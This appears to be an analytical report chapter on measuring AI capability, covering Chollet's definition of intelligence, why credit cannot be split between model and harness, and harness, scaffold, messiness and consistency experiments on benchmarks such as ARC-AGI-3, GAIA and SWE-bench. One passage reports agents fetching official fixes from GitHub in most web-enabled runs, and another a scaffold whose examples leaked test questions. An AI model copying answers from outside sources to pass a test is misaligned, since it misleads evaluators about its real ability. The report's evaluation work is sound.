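In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet rejects a universal scale of intelligence and compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well, so it makes sense to call someone generally fit, but even the fittest person could not survive on Venus. Human thinking is specialised too. People are good at finding short routes between points on a flat map, much worse at finding the longest route, and nearly helpless with shapes in four dimensions. Chollet concludes that a measure of general ability needs a stated range of tasks, and he chooses tasks that matter to people.

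He also objects to measuring skill alone, because developers can produce it by writing the solution into the program or supplying unlimited training data. OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players of the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release some players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

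Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusted for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and practise equally on tasks that neither they nor their developers knew in advance, the one that becomes more skilled is more intelligent.

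In its simplest form, his measure of how hard a task makes generalisation is

$$GD = \frac{H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{TrainSol})}{H(\text{Sol})}$$

*Sol* is the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and *TrainSol* is the shortest program that does perfectly during practice. *H* is again the length of a shortest program, so the numerator is the length of the extra instructions needed to turn the practice solution into a test solution. The difficulty is zero if the practice solution already passes the test and one if it doesn't help.

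This definition still requires someone to decide which tasks count, how much each is worth and how much skill is enough, and Chollet acknowledges that the values are subjective. Someone must also decide what the system may know beforehand. Chollet proposes roughly what babies seem to be born with, such as a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. And because *H* is a program length, the definition again depends on the choice of reference machine.

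Chollet's test, ARC, consists of abstract grid puzzles that people find easy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. A survey of work on ARC, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. That is a good reason to report more than accuracy, but the survey compared performance with running costs, which are different from the experience that Chollet wants to count.

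Chollet's definition also controls for knowledge that a model would use on the job, so it leaves out something useful to a forecaster. It is a better guide to the parts of a job that are new to the model, where efficiency at learning matters more.

### Why there is no fixed share

Once a forecaster has settled on the tasks and their weights, can they attribute, for example, 70% of an agent's success to the model and 30% to its environment?

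The geneticist Richard Lewontin addressed a similar question in 1974. Researchers were dividing the variation in human traits into a share due to genes and a share due to environment, and some treated these shares as a measure of what caused the traits. *Diversity and its causes* recounts Lewontin's objection that the split depends on "the actual distribution of genotypes and environments in the particular population sampled". The shares would change with other people or other environments, even if genes and environments affected the traits in the same way.

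The area of a rectangle illustrates the problem. If a rectangle is ten units wide and ten high, it makes no sense to ask how much of its area of 100 is due to the width. Removing either dimension removes the whole area, so crediting each with what disappears without it would account for 200% of the area.

Differences in area among rectangles can be divided between width and height, but the shares depend on which rectangles are compared. Among four rectangles with widths of 2 or 10 and heights of 9 or 10, width accounts for about 99% of the variance in area. Among four with widths of 9 or 10 and heights of 2 or 10, height accounts for about 99%, even though both sets include the same 10-by-10 square.

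Agents can behave in the same way. These invented success rates are for two models, each with and without a set of tools:

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 5% | 15% |
| Stronger model | 10% | 60% |

Going from the weaker model without tools to the stronger model with tools raises success by 55 points. If the developer changes the model first, that adds 5 points and the tools then add 50. If the developer adds the tools first, they add 10 points and the stronger model then adds 45. An analyst can divide the credit by a rule, such as averaging over the two orders, but the result would depend on that rule and on these four combinations of model and tools.

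Credit for an improvement is easier to divide between causes that do not interact. If tools added ten points to any model's success rate, they would contribute the same amount whether they were added before or after the model improved. When causes multiply, a logarithmic scale can help separate them. For example, doubling a rectangle's width adds the same amount to the logarithm of its area, whatever its height. Similarly, if a scaffold doubled every model's time horizon, a forecaster could separate its effect from the growth in the models. Scaffolds may not behave this way, and only experiments with several models can show whether they do.

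The right question is therefore generally how success changes if a support is removed, not what share of the success is the model's. A tester can answer it by specifying which model, tasks and other supports stay in place, and what the agent gets instead of the removed support. In the table, removing the tools lowers the stronger model's success by 50 points and the weaker model's by 10. Both figures are correct, and a forecaster needs the one for the model and workplace in question.

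### Competence and performance

Even after a careful removal experiment, researchers still have to interpret the failures. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance into linguistics because fluent speakers make mistakes. For example, someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim".

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines need the same distinction between performance and competence, and takes examples from research on babies and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But in experiments, they stare longer at objects that seem to float than at objects resting on a surface. Firestone concludes that babies expect unsupported objects to fall, but that their poor control of their hands hides this expectation.

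Removing an obstacle can also provide stronger evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not learn to talk, but that might be because their throats cannot make the sounds. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This makes it more likely, though not certain, that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

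Firestone calls a comparison between people and machines "species-fair" if it allows for the different limits each works under. Researchers can put human-like limits on the machine, put machine-like limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Human vision is sharp only at the centre, while an image classifier may receive a whole picture in equal detail. The classifier is often limited to a fixed list of labels, while a person can use any word. The two may therefore label the same photograph differently for reasons that have little to do with what either can recognise.

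Comparisons with humans also require an accurate picture of human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses "anthropofabulation" to mean judging other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. Some systems also need different tests. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, note that crows and octopuses live so differently that success means different things for each. They want evaluations to suit a system's niche and to profile several abilities instead of giving one score.

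Success can also mislead. In the 1970s many people thought a machine would need the whole range of human reasoning, including planning and learning, to master chess. People do use those abilities to play chess, but Deep Blue won mostly by searching through moves. Chollet observes that neither the program nor the knowledge of how to build it carried over to anything but similar board games.

Legg and Hutter discuss an extreme case, a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. They do not mind how the machine works, as long as it succeeds across a wide range of environments. That is reasonable if it has been tested across that range. But a forecaster usually has results from a few environments and wants to predict how the system will perform in another. It then matters a great deal whether the system worked out its answers or looked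 them up, because the table may have no entry for the new case.

Competence can't be defined apart from an environment either, because someone has to decide which constraints are incidental. A psychologist studying what babies know about gravity tries to design around their clumsy hands, but that clumsiness is what matters to a parent deciding whether to hand the baby a glass. A forecaster can apply a similar test to an agent that fails because it cannot open a certain kind of file. If the employer would fix that in an afternoon, the failure is weak evidence of how the agent will do in the job, but if the files are going to stay as they are, it should count in full.

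## Experiments that change the software around a model

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is the latest version of Chollet's ARC, and ARC Prize is the nonprofit he co-founded to run it.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) moves from the grid puzzles of earlier versions to turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to explore, guess the goal, learn how the game responds and plan its moves. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number people took, rather than simply measuring the share of games the agent finishes.

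Astra's two headline scores came from different reasoning-effort settings as well as different harnesses. The effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts, was "max" for the 62.7% score and "high" for the 99.9% score. With effort held fixed, the second harness still produced very large gains without any change to the trained network, raising the score from 62.7% to 98.6% at max and from 54.8% to 99.9% at high.

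### What each harness lets the model remember

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to send it the relevant history of the game each time. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward any notes the model writes, but not the private reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning. It also uses *compaction*: when the history grows too long, a summary replaces the older part.

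OpenAI had already found that these two features mattered. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offered an explanation for why GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on puzzle games. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

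GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The model thought for less time before each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. OpenAI gave no score for either setting alone, so its results don't show how much each one contributed.

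Astra was also cheaper to run with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize found that it used 49% fewer tokens on the games it solved in both harnesses.

Astra's score of 99.9% depended on both the model and the software around it. Astra needed the memory to reach that score, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, scored only 38.3% with much the same two features. The comparison is rough because OpenAI tested Sol with its own harness and on a different set of games, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of about 60 points. The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore wrong to give the software all the credit.

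### A shared interface or the developer's settings

ARC Prize wants every model to use the same minimal interface, so that a difference in scores reflects the models rather than engineers' tuning of the software. It also argues that a future general intelligence should be able to solve these games with only its own notes. According to The Decoder, the foundation does not want to measure the human intelligence that goes into building a system for one task.

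In one experiment, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game in a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness probably contained much of the solution to the first game, so the 97.1% is weak evidence of what the model could do alone.

OpenAI replies that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings, so testers should choose the settings that people use. It trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, and it runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests the model in a condition it was not trained for. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its explanation is plausible and consistent with ARC Prize's later results for Astra.

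Unlike the hand-built harness, retained reasoning contains nothing about any particular game until the model has played it. Chollet makes a similar distinction and, according to Noqta, would bar harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general settings that any customer can switch on.

Testing models through the same interface can also favor some of them. Two models may lose different amounts of performance when a harness drops their reasoning, depending on how their developers trained them. The Decoder describes a related dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked some newer features.

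The Provider Adapter score seems the better guide to how Astra will do at ordinary work, because customers can use the same features. The Standard score is still useful because it shows how well a model can write down what a successor would need to know, which matters whenever an agent hands unfinished work to a colleague or to another company's model. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

### Dividing the credit between effort and harness

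ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses. This makes it possible to try out the division of credit that the rectangle example warned against, with real numbers. Reasoning effort is only a stand-in for what the model contributes, since the network is the same throughout, but more effort does mean more of the model's own thinking. Here are the scores at low and max effort:

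| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Max effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from low effort in the Standard harness to max effort in the Provider Adapter adds 81.1 points. Raising the effort first adds 45.2 points, and changing the harness then adds 35.9. Changing the harness first adds 80.5 points, and raising the effort then adds 0.6. Effort therefore accounts for more than half of the gain in the first order and less than 1% in the second.

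One way to settle the matter is to average over the two orders:

$$\text{effort} = \frac{45.2 + 0.6}{2} = 22.9, \qquad \text{harness} = \frac{35.9 + 80.5}{2} = 58.2$$

The two figures add up to 81.1, as they should. Game theorists call this division the Shapley value and use it to share out a team's winnings. It is fair in the sense that neither factor's share depends on which is changed first but, as with Lewontin's genes and environments, the shares still depend on which cases are compared. Astra with no reasoning effort scored 35.2% in the Standard harness and 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. If the comparison starts from no effort instead of low effort, the same rule assigns 14.7 points to effort and 48.7 to the harness.

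The 100% ceiling also distorts the result. Low effort already scores 98.0% with the Provider Adapter, so max effort could add at most two points. Log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), have no upper limit and give a rough correction. Going from low to max effort adds 2.07 log-odds in the Standard harness and 0.36 in the Provider Adapter. Effort still matters less with the better memory, but the ratio between the two gains falls from about 75 to 1 in percentage points to about 6 to 1 in log-odds. The Provider Adapter gain is only 0.6 points, though, which could easily be chance.

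Harder games would be a better test of whether effort still helps once the model can remember. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on these games with a provider adapter, which leaves no room to measure further improvement.

In the Standard column, the score was unexpectedly twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so part of this difference may be luck. A model that does no private reasoning may also put more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the harness doesn't discard. This is a guess, but it would explain why a little reasoning was worse than none only where the harness discarded that reasoning.

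### Three scaffolds on assistant questions

Games that people must learn by playing are an unusually severe test of memory. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) studied more ordinary work. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that may require a general assistant to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. Starace registered the hypotheses and methods in advance, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from the two easier of GAIA's three levels, with three attempts at each question.

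The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model writes a plan, carries it out and judges whether the answer is good enough or needs another round. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without using tools, then starts afresh and follows it.

The scaffold changed accuracy by as much as 28 points. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 56% of the time with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. These are the results for the harder questions, leaving out runs that a software error at Anthropic had spoiled:

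| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace had predicted that the scaffold would matter less for more capable models. This held for the three Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold fell from 25 points for the least capable model to 13 for the next and 3 for the most capable. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, in the same order. Starace concluded that better models will not necessarily need less help from their scaffolds.

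The study has a serious flaw, which Starace acknowledges. The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, but ReAct had a web browser instead of their search tool and had no text editor. ReAct's low scores could come from its tools, its lack of a plan, or both.

Between the two scaffolds with equal tools, scores on the harder questions differ by only about one point for Opus and three for Sonnet, but by 26 for Haiku. Among the Claude models, this matches Starace's prediction. But Gemini, one of the strongest models in the study, still differs by 11 points, so the safest conclusion is that more capable models are not reliably less sensitive to the scaffold. The 28-point gap for Opus is weak evidence for that conclusion.

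Missing runs add to the doubt. Starace planned 6,255 runs and completed 5,907, and all the incomplete sets were for Claude models. Most of the losses came from the software error, which occurred in the planning scaffolds when an agent tried to fetch certain web pages. If those runs count as failures, the 28-point gap shrinks to 14. Excluding them is fairer to the planning scaffolds but may overstate their performance, because questions that lead an agent to fetch many web pages are probably harder than average.

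Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money, although the registered plan had called for it to be on. This setting was the same for all scaffolds, so the comparison between them is even, but it may exaggerate what a planning scaffold would add in normal use, because a written plan could replace some of the missing reasoning. The results show that a scaffold can change GAIA scores a good deal, but they are a poor guide to the size of the change for models with reasoning on.

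### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) covers 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. On some benchmarks, it compares the same models in a scaffold built for that benchmark and in a general one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

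Some of the differences were very large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from this leaderboard in which GPT-5 solved 46% of the software problems in the specialised scaffold and 12% in the general one. A forecaster with only the second score would have badly underestimated what GPT-5 could do.

Logs of individual runs show that scaffolds can make a model look either less or more capable than it is. On the three benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined most closely, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Some of those failures may not reflect the model's ability. Conversely, a scaffold for a customer-service benchmark included actual test questions among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and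 dropped the results.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard's data, which by then covered 18 models, to measure how scaffolds affect cost as well as accuracy. In the strongest cases, switching from the general scaffold to a specialised one made the same accuracy nearly 100 times cheaper. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch could lower the price as much as around two years of progress.

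The hundredfold figure compares the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy in each scaffold, which may involve different models, so it does not show how much moving one model to a better scaffold would save. Kapoor and colleagues kept the model fixed and found that the general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons. Both findings can be true if a specialised scaffold lets a cheap model do what would otherwise take an expensive one.

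Gundlach and colleagues also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do, after allowing for price and benchmark. This is harder to accept because most of the specialised scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the data can't separate how good a scaffold is from how well it suits that benchmark. Their method partly addresses this by accounting for the benchmarks first. But it still estimates the effect of such a scaffold from one benchmark, while each model gets a single estimate that has to fit all the benchmarks it appears on. A model that is excellent at coding and poor at web browsing will therefore appear to have little effect on average. The method gives scaffolds more freedom to fit the data, which could account for some of their lead over models.

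A scaffold's measured effect also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues compare most scaffolds with one general scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. They note that many of the others would have looked amazing against a baseline with no tools. They call the analysis a first pass, and its best-supported finding is that effects vary. One scaffold that lets a model run its code and fix the errors helped every model on a benchmark of scientific data analysis. A scaffold built for web research helped some models on GAIA and hurt others.

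### Experiments that found small effects

If scaffolds often made such large differences, the coding agents that companies have spent years refining should easily beat a plain loop. METR tested this on its time-horizon tasks, partly because critics thought its own scaffolds were holding models back. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Anthropic's Claude Code and ReAct. It ran GPT-5 in both OpenAI's Codex and Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose and rate possible actions.

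METR found no significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct or between Codex and Triframe. To see how much the result depended on the choice of tasks, it drew many random samples from its results and compared the horizons in each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests that METR's scaffold is better but does not establish it. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its horizon, so it did not seem to be short of tokens.

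The test was not entirely fair to the commercial products. They were designed for people who check in on the work, and METR's tasks involve no such people. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. METR also says that its adapted versions of the products had minor flaws. Still, for these two models, the result is fairly good evidence against the critics' claim that plain scaffolds greatly understate the time horizon.

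Vats and Golev, in their ICML 2026 workshop study, also found small differences in success. Within each of their two models, the three harnesses were 0 to 8 points apart, and most of these gaps were too small to distinguish from chance with 50 tasks. Tokens per solved task varied about 40-fold. One model used about 28,000 in the Goose harness and over a million in OpenCode, though Goose counted tokens in its own way, which may have affected the ratio. For anyone paying for the tokens, this was the main difference between the harnesses, and success rates alone would not have shown it.

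Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured how much a score changes when the same setup is run again, which neither METR nor Vats and Golev did. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent, then repeated many of the runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest problems, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison, and rerunning the same harness also altered 13%. Changing the model altered 26%.

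A single run can therefore be misleading. With one DeepSeek model on 445 easier problems, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode. That difference was statistically significant on a standard test, but not when both runs were combined. Liu and Han calculate that an experiment with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, so the small gaps in Vats and Golev's study are weak evidence that harnesses make no difference. Liu and Han's own larger set can usually detect a difference of about five points.

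There were exceptions. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with one Qwen model, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks. A forecaster who measured OpenCode's effect on one of these models and applied it to the other would get even the direction of the effect wrong.

Zhang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion using problems from the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. They ran three models in three harnesses and found that scores varied 7.8 times as much between harnesses as between models. But they picked models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and designed the harnesses to range from bare to elaborate. Within any one harness, their models were at most five points apart. In Claude Code, Liu and Han's models solved from 10 to 37 of the 45 hard problems. Liu and Han's harnesses were all finished products.

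Both studies can be right about what they compared. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar ability, so their figure of 7.8 doesn't measure how much harnesses matter compared with models in general. Their evidence that harnesses change the models' ranking is weak. They count six reversals among nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200.

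### Missing parts and elaborate planning

A scaffold may help a lot when it supplies something that the task requires and the model lacks, such as memory or feedback, and much less when it adds elaborate planning to a loop that already works. This would explain why retaining reasoning greatly improved the ARC-AGI-3 scores while Claude Code hardly beat ReAct, which already let the model act and see the results.

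Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. They also ran Opus 5 in Claude Code once without the file-editing tools and once without the command line. Each time, it scored within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard problems, presumably because the remaining tools could do the same job.

The software around a model can also supply the answer itself. When Liu and Han first gave agents web access, the agents fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off access.

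Mini-SWE-agent has no way to shorten a long history, yet it came within about a point of Claude Code on average over the four models that Liu and Han tested on both sets of problems. Most software repairs apparently fit in the context window. With one Qwen model, 11 of the 45 hard problems did overflow it, but the other harnesses failed most of those as well. Lacking a support does little harm on tasks that don't need it, so the large effect of missing memory on ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence about long games than about coding.

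Some of the evidence fits less well. Gemini scored 11 points higher on GAIA with planner-then-executor than with Planner-Actor-Rater, although both setups had the same tools. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, moving from a bare harness to one with better-managed context and automatic retries raised the average score by 4.8 points. Adding elaborate features other than planning, such as constant self-checking and the ability to return to an earlier state, raised it by another 5.2 points.

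Planning can also lower accuracy. Haiku, the weaker model, did worse with planner-then-executor than with plain ReAct at both levels of GAIA, and its accuracy on the easier questions was only about half as high. It may have written poor plans and then followed them. This is uncertain because ReAct had different tools, but Haiku also did far worse with planner-then-executor than with Planner-Actor-Rater, where it could revise its plan after seeing what went wrong.

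The missing-parts explanation may well be right that Gemini lacked its usual reasoning on GAIA and that the plan supplied it. But if anything that helps counts as having been missing, no result could disprove the explanation. To make it testable, researchers would have to read the logs of failed runs, state which support was missing and which tasks the agent should complete once it is restored, and only then run the agent again.

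Liu and Han came close to doing this. They noticed that OpenCode did not ask a model to continue when a response hit the length limit. With the Qwen model on which OpenCode had trailed the other harnesses, 34 runs ended this way and 33 of them failed. They then took the 73 tasks on which any of that model's OpenCode runs had ended at the limit, and ran each twice with the old limit and twice with a higher one. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. If the limit had no effect, a difference that large would arise about 8% of the time, so the result favours the explanation but does not settle it.

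## Results on tidy, messy and machine-checked tasks

Most tasks in the harness experiments had a clear goal and a program to grade the result, but a lot of real work has neither. A client may ask for a better website without saying what would make it better, and the site may keep changing during the work. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much such details matter. Two contractors and a researcher went through the tasks that take people a minute or more and noted which of 16 features each one had. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has.

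| Feature | A task has it if |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | it comes from a real problem or represents a whole real job, and nobody has simplified it |
| Limited resource | the agent can use up something it needs, such as a fixed number of guesses |
| Hard to reset | the agent cannot easily get back to the starting point |
| Irreversible mistakes | a fairly weak human worker might well do permanent damage in the first half of the job |
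| Changing environment | things change even when the agent does nothing |
| Unclear causes | the agent cannot easily tell whether its own actions had a given effect |
| Human grading | a program alone cannot score the result |
| Implicit requirements | a result can meet every stated condition and still be useless, and the grader checks for this |
| Unstated scoring | the agent has to choose what to do without knowing exactly what counts |
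| Opponents | other agents or programs exploit its mistakes |
| No way to check | the task gives the agent no means of testing its answer |
| Real-time coordination | the agent must work with others, or manage several processes at once |
| Self-modification | the agent must change itself or build itself a new tool |
| Self-improvement | the agent must make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |
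| Information seeking | the agent needs facts that it could not know in advance |
| Novel situation | an unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty |

If an agent is told to train a good small language model and the instructions mention only accuracy, speed is still an implicit requirement. A model that takes a minute to produce each word fragment would be useless even if it were accurate enough. Causes are unclear when an agent is tuning a network of computers that sometimes slows down for unstated reasons. If the network slows after the agent makes a small change, the agent may wrongly blame the change.

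The average task had a messiness score of only 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so even the tasks in their set that count as messy for a benchmark are fairly tidy compared with research.

### Lower success but similar progress

Longer tasks are harder regardless of messiness, so Kwa and colleagues first predicted each task's success rate from its length, then compared the prediction with the actual rate. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, averaged across models. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain.

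This relationship cannot stay linear at high scores. If it did, going from the average task to a research paper with a score of 12 would mean a drop of about 71 points, more than the 65% that o3, the best model in the study, averaged on the main set of tasks.

Progress was about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 points in both groups, and the messier group showed no sign of a plateau. This gives some support to extrapolating from tidy benchmarks, but the evidence only covers tasks with a messiness score of 8 or less.

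The logs of individual runs suggest that agents failed because they often could not tell whether their answers were right unless they had tests to run, and because they tended to act before looking for information. In one task, the instructions mentioned a guide to an unfamiliar interface, but agents typically guessed the commands and opened the guide only after an error. Felin and Koenderink's worry about agents that receive all their cues in advance seems justified for these models.

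Those models are now old. In January 2026, METR reported that a follow-up had found similar time horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. METR attributed this partly to poor perception. None of the 16 messiness features covers visual perception, so a low messiness score does not mean a task is easy for a model. METR also still listed messiness as one way its benchmarks differ from real work.

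### Why the correlation cannot isolate one factor

The messiness score weights every feature equally, so the 8-point figure averages over features that may have very different effects. Some features also tend to occur together. For example, a task that needs a human grader will often have vague scoring rules and no tests to run. If agents fail at it, any of the three could be responsible.

Messy tasks also tend to be long, and the study had very few short ones. Kwa and colleagues also note that they chose features they expected to trouble the models of the time. The correlation may therefore be inflated, and it may not hold for later models with different weaknesses.

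Even the adjustment for length can mislead, because messiness slows people down as well. Kwa and colleagues showed this by making one of their own tasks messier. The original asked for a fact "according to the AR report", which the agent had to find in a set of folders. In the messier version, the folders had random numbers for names, the files had names such as "my_file", and the question no longer mentioned the report. People took 53 minutes on this version, up from 24 on the original, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 50% of its runs, up from 34%.

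This is probably because o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the actual name was "ARA report", and then guessed. When it did not have the name, it searched more widely. There were only about a hundred runs, and if they were split evenly between the versions, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 10% of the time.

Adjusting for task length makes the messier version look even better. At the time, o1 had a time horizon *h* of about 39 minutes. Under the simple formula *p* = *h*/(*h* + *t*), where *t* is task length, it should succeed at 62% of 24-minute tasks and 42% of 53-minute tasks. It scored 28 points below expectations on the tidy version and 8 points above them on the messy one. A feature that slows people a lot but harms an agent only slightly could look helpful after this adjustment.

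The experiment does not isolate one factor either, because it changed both the names and the question. Dropping the misleading name probably helped o1, which may have hidden some harm from the scrambled folders. To measure the effect of a single feature, testers would need pairs of tasks that differ only in that feature, such as the same programming job with and without its unit tests. They would also need to test several models, because the harness experiments showed that a change can help one model and hurt another.

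### Easy questions asked many times

Models sometimes fail at tasks that are about as tidy as possible. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The models had no tools or scaffold.

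The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the names, the wording or the picture but call for the same skill. Kelly and colleagues asked each question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time.

They also used a much stricter score, the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each. That takes 16 correct answers in a row. If *c*ⱼ is the number of correct answers out of six on question *j*, a family's score is

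$$F = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

Each factor is the chance that four answers picked from the six are all correct. A model that makes one mistake in 24 attempts gets a factor of 5/15 for the question with the mistake and 1 for the others, so it scores 33% for the family even though 96% of its answers were right.

On this score, the five best models averaged 86%. The table shows three of them, along with a much weaker model, GPT-6 Luna:

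| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The drop from the first column to the last combines two kinds of failure. A model may answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, or it may get the question wrong every time. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to each kind.

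Nearly all of Astra's errors come from questions that it always gets wrong. If its errors were random, with a 97.8% chance of success on each try, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. If it always failed the same 2.2% of questions, scattered among the families, it would get all 16 right about 91.5% of the time. The actual figure is 92.4%. Repeated tries barely help Astra, raising its success rate from 97.8% to 97.9% after four tries, whereas Luna gains more than ten points from four tries.

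Kelly and colleagues conclude that the top models rarely lack the underlying ability, because they get at least one answer right in nearly every family of four questions. This seems too generous, since a model that could never answer one of the four would still pass that test easily. They have better evidence that models struggle with particular questions rather than a whole skill, because a model that fails one question is only slightly more likely to fail the others in its family. In one family, 15 of the 18 models did badly on the same variant and well on the other three questions.

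### How the choice of questions affects the scores

The exam over-represents easy questions that models get wrong. Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions between May and July 2026 and kept only those that some model on a test panel got wrong at least once in four tries. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would get an everyday question wrong, which is presumably much less often.

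The filter is not very severe. The five models on the original panel each tried every original question four times, which gave each question 20 chances to cause an error. A question that each model gets wrong only 2% of the time would still have had about a one-in-three chance of being included. Of the 18 models tested on the exam, 16 came out after the questions were finished, so nobody could have chosen questions that those models had failed.

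However, newer models may share their predecessors' weaknesses. The panel grew to seven models, with three from Google's Gemini family, three versions of Claude and only one model from OpenAI. Questions that are hard for Gemini or Claude therefore had more chances to be included than questions that are hard for OpenAI's models, which may have helped OpenAI in the rankings.

The selection of questions favoured people. Four people attempted each original question without a calculator or other tools, and Kelly and colleagues dropped the whole family if fewer than three of them were right. On the remaining questions, people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models were on a single try. Nobody asked people the same question repeatedly or tested them on the variants. If every answer had an independent 90.8% chance of being right, a person would get 16 in a row right about 21%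 of the time. The real figure could be much higher, but the exam gives no evidence that people are more consistent than the best models.

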